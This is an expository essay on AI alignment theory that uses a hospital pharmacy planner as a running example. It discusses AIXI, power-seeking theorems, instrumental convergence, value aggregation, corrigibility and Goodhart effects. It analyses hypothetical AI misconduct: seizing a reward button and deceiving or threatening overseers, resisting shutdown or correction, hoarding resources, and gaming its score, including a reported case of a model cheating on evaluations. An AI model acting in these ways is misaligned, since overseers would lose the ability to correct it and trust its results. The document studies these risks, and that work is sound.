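If the developers read every component and run the assembled system without distilling it, the system contains no hidden goals or triggers. One of its modules may still be a planner like the one in the hospital pharmacy, and any danger from that planner comes from how it pursues an objective everyone can read. The clearest example is a theoretical agent far simpler to describe than any real AI system.

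### An agent defined by one equation

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. It acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a reward r_k, which is a number. It continues until cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of action in a single line:

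a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ(q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The terms are easiest to follow from right to left:

- q is a computer program that might be producing everything the agent experiences, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The program's weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more.
- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition after the colon keeps only the programs that respond to the agent's actions with exactly the given observations and rewards. A program that contradicts the agent's past experience drops out.
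- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle.
- Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what might happen next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it takes another.
- arg max returns the action that makes the whole expression largest.

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight. If it is correct, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. If the longer program is correct, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 5. The left lever's expected reward is 8/9 × 1 ≈ 0.89 and the right lever's is 1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56, so AIXI pulls the left one. If the right lever could give 10, its expected reward would be about 1.11 and AIXI would pull it instead.

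Nobody can run AIXI, because the last sum covers every possible program. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this its major drawback. Researchers have built rough approximations, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI also sets the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is the average reward an agent would earn across all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones counting for more.

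### The reward is only a number

AIXI is as well understood as a decision-maker can be, since every symbol in its definition has an exact meaning. But none of those symbols represents people, harm, or the reason someone chose to give a reward.

Hutter imagines AIXI controlling a humanoid robot whose reward depends partly on its own condition, such as its battery level, and partly on human teachers. Suppose the teachers press a button to reward good work. The programs that best explain the robot's experience will include one in which the reward rises whenever somebody presses the button. In that program, good work leads to reward, but so does deceiving or threatening a teacher, or taking the button and pressing it. The equation ranks these options only by total reward. An agent that controlled the button could collect the maximum reward in every remaining cycle, so it would also gain from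 stopping people who tried to take the button back.

Hutter lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the questions researchers should study before anyone risks the experiment. He thinks AIXI probably would not hack its own reward system the way a person takes drugs, because it would die and lose its long-term reward, though he points readers to work that disagrees. His reason applies only to hacks that destroy the agent. If a hack left the agent working, long-term reward would be a reason for AIXI to carry it out.

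According to Hutter, many of the answers probably depend on AIXI's upbringing. An AIXI raised to expect maximal reward forever after death would probably kill itself, and one raised to expect minimal reward would not, though both would follow the same equation. The builders of a mechanistically constructed model have an advantage because they know what their system has learned as well as how it learns. With the full list of AIXI's programs and weights, they could see that it expected more reward from seizing the button than from working, but they would still have to change the objective or keep the button out of reach.

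### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Builders cannot count on spotting every harmful plan in advance. The programmers of the old Stockfish could not foresee its moves, but they could confidently predict that it would beat them, because they knew what it was built to achieve and how good it was at achieving it. The builders of any planner that is better than they are at its task are in the same position.

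Engineers can run a chess program to see what it chooses, and doing so is harmless. With a planner that acts in the world, they have to run it in a simulation, which may be wrong, or have it submit plans for approval. For example, a pharmacist could check every order the planner places before it goes out. But the purpose of one order among thousands may be hard to see, just as a strong chess move often looks pointless to a weaker player until several moves later. In a constructed system, the engineers could also use its model of the world to forecast a plan's effects, but they would have to think to ask about the effect that matters.

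### Why different goals lead to similar means

People who can't predict a capable planner's moves can still ask what kinds of result its choices tend to produce. The researcher Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012 and 2014, proposed an answer that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. It starts from the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Staying in operation, keeping the same goal, improving its own abilities, and acquiring technology and resources would help the agent achieve most of those goals. An intelligent agent is therefore likely to pursue these intermediate aims whatever its final goal. The argument doesn't assume malice or a survival instinct. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent that sets out to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole planet, including its people,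 into computing equipment.

The same reasoning applies on a small scale to the pharmacy. A large stock of a scarce drug would help the planner whether its objective is to minimize unfilled requests, waiting time, or the chance of running out. Under any of these objectives, the planner might stockpile the drug and leave other hospitals short, although no line of its code mentions hoarding. If the objective were to minimize spending, stockpiling would count against a plan, so the tendency holds for many objectives but not all.

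### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the argument a mathematical form using Markov decision processes, which consist of states and actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The researchers ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

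Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose any of nine other permanent outcomes. Only these outcomes carry rewards, and the ten rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each outcome is equally likely to have the largest reward, so switching off is best one time in ten, whatever the shape of the distribution.

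Shuffling any ten different rewards among the outcomes gives the same answer. Of the 10! possible arrangements, 9! put the largest reward on shutting down, which is one in ten. Turner and colleagues build their proof on such shuffling, so they don't have to assume that rewards are independent draws. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. An agent that has shut down can reach only one outcome, so policies that maximise average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

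The researchers also define the power of a state s as the average, over reward functions R, of the best an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R is the total discounted reward under an optimal policy, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward of the starting state because the agent cannot control it, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5. A state from which the agent can go straight to any of the nine outcomes has a power of 0.9, the expected value of the largest of nine draws.

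How far ahead the agent looks makes a large difference. Suppose an agent that stays on must enter a waiting state before it can pick its outcome. If γ is 0, only the next state counts, so the agent compares just the waiting state with the off state, and switching off is best half the time. This somewhat supports Mayer's suggestion to limit how many steps ahead a planner searches, although a planner that can't look ahead is also less useful.

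Gaining power can also slow an agent down. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route leaves three outcomes open and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal two times out of three because it reaches its outcomes sooner.

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and policies learned by training are rarely optimal. They also don't yet know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others. But a constructed planner may fit the theory better than a trained network, because its builders designed it to search for the highest-scoring plan.

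### How much follows from random goals

Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so real objectives are not random draws. If the designers of the ten-outcome agent gave switching off the highest reward, it would always be the best choice. But a designed objective can also make shutdown less likely to be the best choice than a random one would. Most systems are built to do a job, and a system that is off does no work, so an objective that counts only finished work ranks shutdown near the bottom. One in ten is not an estimate for any real system, but the example gives builders a reason to check how their objective ranks shutdown.

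In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals for the sake of argument but disputes what follows from it. Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires because the attempt would require them to give up too much and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that has to fetch milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way.

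Gallow then considers an agent with randomly chosen desires about how the world might turn out. In a one-off choice between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either. In the ten-outcome case, switching off would also be best half the time if chance picked among the nine outcomes after the agent stayed on and the rewards came from a symmetric distribution. Switching off is best only one time in ten because the agent can choose among the nine.

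Random desires do favour some kinds of act, according to Gallow:

- *Acts that leave less to chance.* An act with many possible results is an average of good and bad ones, so it seldom comes out on top. In an illustration with three acts, the most predictable one is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.
- *Acts that preserve the agent's desires.* In a simple case, changed desires would commit the agent to one prize, while its present desires leave it free to choose between two. It is more likely than not to keep them.
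- *Acts that lead to more choices later.* Suppose that each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. It will very probably wait on the first day, because only one of the many prizes requires stopping then.

Gallow finds no such tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. In one example, an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, because it can lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that the thesis gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe, and that showing an outcome is more likely falls far short of showing it is likely.

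Gallow and Turner's team largely agree about an ordinary off switch, because an agent that stays on usually keeps more choices open. Gallow's doubts matter most for the later steps of the argument, from keeping options open to gathering resources and then to harming people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a similar doubt about the last step. They compare AI systems to states that seek power without destroying every competitor, and suggest that a system might want some power but not enough to seek human extinction.

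*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The second objection matters less for a constructed planner, because its builders can look up how it scores plans. If it scores every future by its present objective, a plan that lets people replace that objective will usually score badly, whether or not scoring plans this way is rational.

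### Replacing the planner's goal

One response is to find the goal inside the planner and change it. A proposal called retargeting the search would do this to a trained network. Developers would use interpretability tools to find the part of the network that searches for plans and the network's internal concept of what people want, then point the search at that concept. The proposal's supporters argue that if the tools were good enough, developers would not need more complicated alignment schemes.

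The plan to retarget a network assumes that it contains a general search process whose target can be changed, and that it has already learned a concept suitable as the new target. Critics doubt the first assumption. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans, so most of its skill may lie in shortcuts that suggest a few good candidates. Those shortcuts may suit only the old goal. If programmers retargeted the chess engine Stockfish to own as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. Supporters reply that a general search process would generate its own shortcuts and intermediate goals by treating each smaller problem as another search. Critics also argue that retargeting needs very good interpretability tools, while some other methods benefit even from poor ones. For example, when two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, one could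 use such tools to point out suspicious activity inside the other.

Mechanistic construction would settle much of this dispute. In the pharmacy, the planner's objective is written in a known place, and an engineer can replace it in minutes. The engineer would also have to find any shortcuts left over from the old objective, such as a rule that never considers ordering less than the forecast. Choosing which goal to install is a separate problem. The convergence argument applies equally to the new goal, so a planner whose new goal is slightly wrong could still have reasons to resist correction.

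### Building services instead of a general planner

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, would avoid the general planner altogether. He objects that studies of superintelligence usually picture a single mind pursuing a goal, while actual AI systems are products of research and development that perform particular tasks. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, has a service for every kind of task, including developing new services. The services together cover every task, so no single system has to be general. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of this technology but not central to it. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the model still fitted reality quite well, though language models had developed in ways he had not expected.

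The convergence argument is weaker for bounded services because they have fewer outcomes to choose from and less time to benefit from power. The pharmacy could replace its planner with a service that proposes one week's orders within a fixed budget and is scored only on that week. Avoiding a shutdown the following week would then not raise its score. The drawback for the hospital is that such a service would not build up stock for a shortage expected in three months.

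Under Drexler's model, there would still be demand for less bounded systems. One critic points out that an agent able to earn money with little or no supervision would be enormously valuable to its owner, even if separate services could do all the same productive work. People could also combine harmless services into a system that behaves like an agent. The proponents of constructability consider the services route very safe but unstable in the very long run. Their wider plan depends on every laboratory keeping its most powerful AI systems confined, and they do not think the world is heading that way.

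## What should the system be built to value, and who decides?

Builders who can replace a planner's goal in minutes still have to choose the new goal. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with refusal circuits, groups of components that make a language model decline certain requests. A developer who understands such a circuit can audit it and change what it does, but can't learn from it what the model should value. According to their survey, most researchers treat these as separate problems, using interpretability to verify and control behaviour and other methods to specify the behaviour they want.

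Explaining what a model does is also a different kind of problem from deciding what it should do. An account of a refusal circuit consists of facts, such as which words activate it and which components it suppresses. Whether the model ought to refuse a request is a question about what is right, and David Hume observed in 1739 that facts alone can't entail an answer to such a question. Suppose developers discover that a circuit makes the model refuse every question about drug overdoses. They can call this a fault only if they also believe that the model should help some of the people who ask, such as a nurse treating an overdose, and they can't settle that by studying the circuit in more detail.

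### Ten doses and fifteen patients

Suppose the hospital pharmacy has ten doses of a drug, and fifteen patients need it before the next delivery.

| Patients | Number | Doses needed by each | Chance of survival without the drug | Chance of survival with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 10 | 1 | 70% | 95% |
| Severely ill | 5 | 2 | 10% | 40% |

The hospital could give the planner either of these rules:

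- *Most survivors*: use the doses where they raise the expected number of survivors most. The ten moderately ill patients get one dose each, and on average 10 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.10 = 10 patients survive.
- *Sickest first*: treat the patients in the greatest danger. The five severely ill patients get two doses each, and on average 10 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.40 = 9 patients survive.

The two rules give the drug to entirely different patients. People who favour "most survivors" can argue that it saves one more life. People who favour "sickest first" can answer that the moderately ill would probably recover without the drug, while the five severely ill patients would each have a 90% chance of dying without it. Treatment also raises a severely ill patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, compared with 25 for a moderately ill patient.

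The engineers can open the planner, find the rule "most survivors", and prove that the planner applies it correctly. If the rule were "sickest first", they could prove the same thing just as easily. Inspection may still influence the choice of rule. A hospital committee might approve "most survivors" because it sounds harmless, then reconsider when the engineers show that five patients would get nothing. But another committee could find the same result acceptable, and inspecting the code would not reveal which committee was right.

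### Following instructions or satisfying preferences

One answer is to build a system that does what its user asks. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. This leaves the choice of values to the user, which works well when one competent person is entitled to decide, but an obedient system will also serve a user with bad aims. Users can also give conflicting instructions. In the pharmacy, two ward doctors could each tell the planner to send them all ten doses. The planner then needs a rule about whose instruction counts, and that rule decides which patients get the drug.

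A second answer is to satisfy people's preferences, including those they haven't put into words. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016. In these, designers assume that a person has a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome), and the system tries to learn it through interaction.

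Both methods infer values from behaviour, which is ambiguous evidence. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) points out that someone's choice of one output over another may reflect a deep moral commitment, a whim, social conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system. The record looks the same in each case. In a 2021 study of kidney allocation, a problem much like the ten doses, McElfresh and colleagues examined how people can become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences. A developer could try to correct for such effects to recover people's "true" values. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether those values correspond to anything real, and warn that someone could abuse the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

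Preferences also differ from person to person. RLHF normally assumes that everyone's comparisons reflect a single true reward function, and treats disagreement as noise. If the people giving feedback hold different values, training still combines their answers, but nobody has chosen how it should do so.

### What voting theory shows

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. A small vote shows why this is hard. Suppose a pharmacist, a ward doctor and a patients' representative must agree on a rule for the doses, and they add a lottery as a third option.

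| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Most survivors | Sickest first | Lottery |
| Ward doctor | Sickest first | Lottery | Most survivors |
| Patients' representative | Lottery | Most survivors | Sickest first |

Two of the three voters prefer "most survivors" to "sickest first", two prefer "sickest first" to the lottery, and two prefer the lottery to "most survivors". The majority preferences form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides who gets the drug.

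The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take a finite group of two or more voters who each rank at least three options. No method of turning their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Consistency*: the group ranking compares every pair of options, and if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
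- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two options.
- *No dictator*: there is no single voter whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's preference.

Majority voting between pairs of options meets every condition except consistency. To get a consistent ranking without a dictator, designers usually give up independence, so opinions about C can affect how the group ranks A and B. Many methods do this, and they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

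| Method | How it works | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second place | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places, then repeat | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Where majorities form a circle, ignore the narrowest one | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the methods. C beats B by 25 points to 24 under the Borda count, but B would beat C by 13 votes to 10 if A dropped out. Someone has to choose the method before the vote, and people who know roughly how the others will vote can tell which method favours them.

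Ratings contain more information than rankings, and Arrow's conditions don't rule out adding them up. But adding them assumes that a 7 from one person means the same as a 7 from another, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's answer out of ten, with honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the person who thinks 3 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what that person wanted. The median would stay at 6, so exaggerating wouldn't help here. In elections generally, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

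### The case for aggregating openly

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that AI developers should use social choice theory, because developers who collect feedback from many people are already aggregating it. They expect deliberate aggregation to be fairer, to catch considerations that a narrower group would miss, and to win wider acceptance. Ignoring the theory can also let duplicate options change the outcome. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately. If its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Chatbots often produce nearly identical answers, and some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, which is very vulnerable to such duplicates.

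Their main proposal adds an explicit step to RLHF. A jury ranks the possible answers to each prompt, a stated formula combines the rankings, and the system learns from the result. In another version, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each answer, and a voting rule picks the winner. Mechanistic construction suits this approach because the voting rule could be a module that everyone can read. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, likewise describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

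The theory doesn't determine who should vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ideally everyone affected by a system would have a say, with others speaking for small children and animals. Since developers can't ask everyone, they could select a representative group, much as some governments select citizens' assemblies. Whether an expert's vote should count for more is open to debate, and in the pharmacy it could determine the outcome. Sometimes a group can split up instead of deciding together. People who disagree about restaurants can eat separately, and communities with different values could each have their own AI system. Splitting up wouldn't help the fifteen patients, because they all depend on the same ten doses.

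### How much communication agreement requires

Instead of voting, a group might talk until everyone agrees. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much communication this would take. In the model, N agents, both human and artificial, discuss M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by no more than ε, with a probability above 1 − δ.

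Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M N² log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum communication the agents need to reach agreement, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 also doubles it. These results assume that the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, that every message arrives intact, and that nobody tries to mislead anyone. Nayebi argues that agreement can only be harder for real groups. The paper concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and recommends seeking consensus on a small list.

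This formula alone doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. For 10 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 660,000 bits if we ignore the constant of proportionality, which is less than a typical digital photograph. The cost becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is enormous, for example because people want a separate objective for each situation. It can also become prohibitive under a stronger bound that Nayebi proves for a narrower class of methods:

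M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

Here D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. In these methods, the agents first build a shared set of starting beliefs, and no single bit can shift the evidence by more than a fixed factor. The proof also assumes a particular structure in the agents' initial knowledge. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient produce more than a billion states, so D can be huge. But these are worst cases, and agents whose beliefs are already close might agree much sooner.

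The model also leaves out the disagreement in the pharmacy. Nayebi's agents share the same objectives but have different beliefs. The pharmacist and the ward doctor differ on how much an extra survivor matters compared with a better chance for the sickest, so more messages about survival rates would not settle their disagreement, even if they both accepted every figure.

### Conflicts between written principles

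Another answer is to write the values down. Bai and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. People write a list of principles, a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its answers in light of them, and developers train the system on the results. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Outsiders can read a written list and object to it, which is a great advantage, but someone must still decide what goes on it. Bai and colleagues chose their first principles informally, for research purposes, while Ganguli and colleagues (2023) explored basing a constitution on public input.

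Principles that everyone accepts can conflict when a system applies them. As Spizzirri points out, "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. Similarly, a hospital with only ten doses of a drug could adopt both "save as many patients as possible" and "never abandon the sickest" and still not know which patients should get them.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will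 halve IT costs, with no caveats. A model that writes it does the task as instructed but may harm the business.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, or about 73%. In over 70,000, or about 23%, the disagreement was substantial across most of the models.

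Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things, so the researchers also tested five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three language models, including one of the five being tested, judged whether each answer complied. The judges found fault with all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. In such cases, the researchers found contradictory principles and ambiguous passages in the spec. The judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same principle differently.

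The 73% figure doesn't apply to everyday requests, because the researchers designed the scenarios to force a conflict. Faulty training could also explain some of the failures. But the study shows that even a detailed, published specification can contain contradictions. Where the specification gives no clear guidance, trained models default to their own tendencies. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and Google's Gemini emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. A constructed planner has no such tendencies unless its builders put them there, so the builders have to write a rule for each conflict or accept that the planner will have no way to resolve it. Choosing those rules is still just as hard, although written rules are easier to criticise.

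### The specification trap

Spizzirri goes further and argues that no fixed statement of values will be enough for highly capable, autonomous systems, however carefully people write it. The argument combines three claims:

- *The is-ought gap*: data about what people choose can't establish what is right, as Hume's observation implies.
- *Value pluralism*: the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If so, there is no correct set of weights for combining them into one score.
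- *The extended frame problem*: a capable system changes the world in ways that alter what the original values mean. For example, its builders may require it to obtain consent, by which they mean explicit approval. Users who grow attached to the system may then approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the builders' definition can't tell this apart from free consent.

According to Spizzirri, known solutions to each of these problems run into the others. Developers could respond to pluralism by keeping several objectives separate and discarding only options that do worse than another option on every objective. Neither dose rule would be discarded, since one saves more patients and the other gives the sickest a better chance. But the system must still allocate the doses, so it has to weigh the objectives, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Because of the is-ought gap, more data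 about people's choices can't establish the right weights. Even if it could, the meaning of the objectives might change once the system was in use.

Spizzirri agrees that revising a specification is the right direction, and says a specification becomes a trap only when it stops responding to the process it governs. But Spizzirri argues that regular retraining merely "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system's target stays fixed between updates. Spizzirri instead calls for an open specification, in which the system's values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, develop continuously through interaction with people.

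The reply is stronger than Spizzirri allows, because an open specification doesn't remove the first two problems. Spizzirri concedes that nothing can close the is-ought gap and that an open system must still choose between conflicting values whenever it acts. The remaining problem is that the world changes, so the question is whether people can revise the specification quickly enough. Spizzirri accepts that periodic updates work while the gap between the specification and the world stays tolerable, and that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. A committee that reviews the pharmacy's allocation rule every month, and can suspend it overnight, is probably fast enough, but it might be much too slow for an autonomous system that changes its surroundings within hours. Spizzirri expects the problem to grow with a system's abilities, which is plausible,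 but doesn't show when revision would start to fail.

An open specification would also give up much of the benefit of constructing a system. The engineers' proof covers a planner with one particular objective, so it would no longer apply if the planner kept revising its own concept of medical need. Spizzirri acknowledges that such a system's values might drift away from human ones, that people might manipulate their development, and that verifying an open specification would be at least as hard as verifying a fixed one.

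### Accepting correction while values are undecided

A more cautious answer is to leave the hardest questions about values open and build a system that is "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that AI systems be uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to defer to human correction. Another proposal gives a system five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing its task. No amount of success at the task could then justify disabling the switch. This fits Nayebi's advice to agree on a short list, since people with very different moral views may all want to be able to turn a machine off.

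Spizzirri objects that Russell's system treats people's utility function as uncertain but assumes they have one. In practice, a planner that accepts correction also still needs a way to decide where to send the doses. If it refers every decision to the pharmacist, the pharmacist is choosing between the rules, which would work for one shortage but not for thousands of routine orders. If it acts without asking, it needs a default rule, which somebody has to choose in advance. It also needs a rule for whose corrections to accept, since the ward doctor and the patients' representative may give it opposite ones. If the planner holds back all ten doses while they argue, an average of only 7.5 of the fifteen patients will survive, fewer than under either rule.

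## Can a written specification be got right?

Suppose the hospital committee settles its argument and chooses "most survivors". The engineers still have to turn that phrase into a quantity the planner can calculate. The planner has no data on who will survive. It has stock levels, delivery dates and a list of requests from the wards, so the engineers set it to maximise the share of requests that the pharmacy fills each day. This share is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want.

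Filling more requests usually helps more patients. But a dose that expires in an hour counts as much as a fresh one, and a request to restock a cupboard counts as much as one for a patient who is getting worse. If the planner can raise its score by sending out nearly expired doses and putting the cupboards first, it will. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a specification in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described an agent that learned to earn a high score in a racing video game without finishing the course.

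METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into the same gap in June 2026 when it tried to measure how long a task, in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol is a trained model, and a constructed planner would not pick up a habit of cheating from training. But it could still choose a plan that games the score, because it compares plans by their scores and can't distinguish that plan from any other high-scoring one.

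Reading the objective helps the engineers only if they notice what is missing from it. The module correctly computes the share of requests filled, as labelled, but nobody specified that the doses must still be usable at the bedside. An engineer could add that requirement in a minute once someone had thought of it. How much damage the remaining omissions do depends on how hard the planner searches and how large the errors in its score can be.

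### Choosing the best of a thousand plans

Goodhart's law, an informal rule named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to safety, and warns that a proxy for harm may agree with human judgement in normal situations but reliably diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy.

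For example, suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans. Each has a true value V, which the planner can't see, and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The proxy score U has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring plan gets about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Since the true value V and the error X vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any high score. The winning plan therefore has a true value of about 2.3 and an error of about 2.3.

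| Plans compared | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The planner overestimates its chosen plan every time, and the overestimate grows as it searches more. The search is still worthwhile, because a plan picked at random has an average value of 0. A planner with a perfect measure would have found a plan with a value of 3.24. A worse proxy makes the search less useful. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 10 but has a value of about 1.

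### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes when very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error will typically be above 1,400 and the second largest around 600. The true values nearly all lie between −3 and 3, so they almost never affect which plan wins. The winner typically scores over 1,400, but its true value averages about 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

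Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They consider a system that accepts only options whose proxy score, the true value plus an error, exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to that of an option picked at random. This happens because when a sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one extreme value usually accounts for nearly all of it, and here that value is the error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected true value grows without limit, provided that the true value has no upper bound.

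Developers of language models already use a precaution against bad proxies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. Training then aims to maximise

E[U(π)] − β · D(π‖π₀)

where π is the trained model's behaviour, π₀ the original model's, and β the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q and equals 0 when they are the same.

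Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty for diverging from the original model can fail completely when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², so one answer in a million has a reward above 1,000. If training makes such answers appear once in a hundred, they add at least 10 to the average reward, for a divergence of only about 0.08. One answer in a trillion has a reward above a million, but training has to produce such answers only once in 100,000 to add the same 10, for a divergence of about 0.00015. A model can therefore reach any average reward at almost no penalty by going further into the tail, while nearly all of its answers stay the same and the true value is unchanged.

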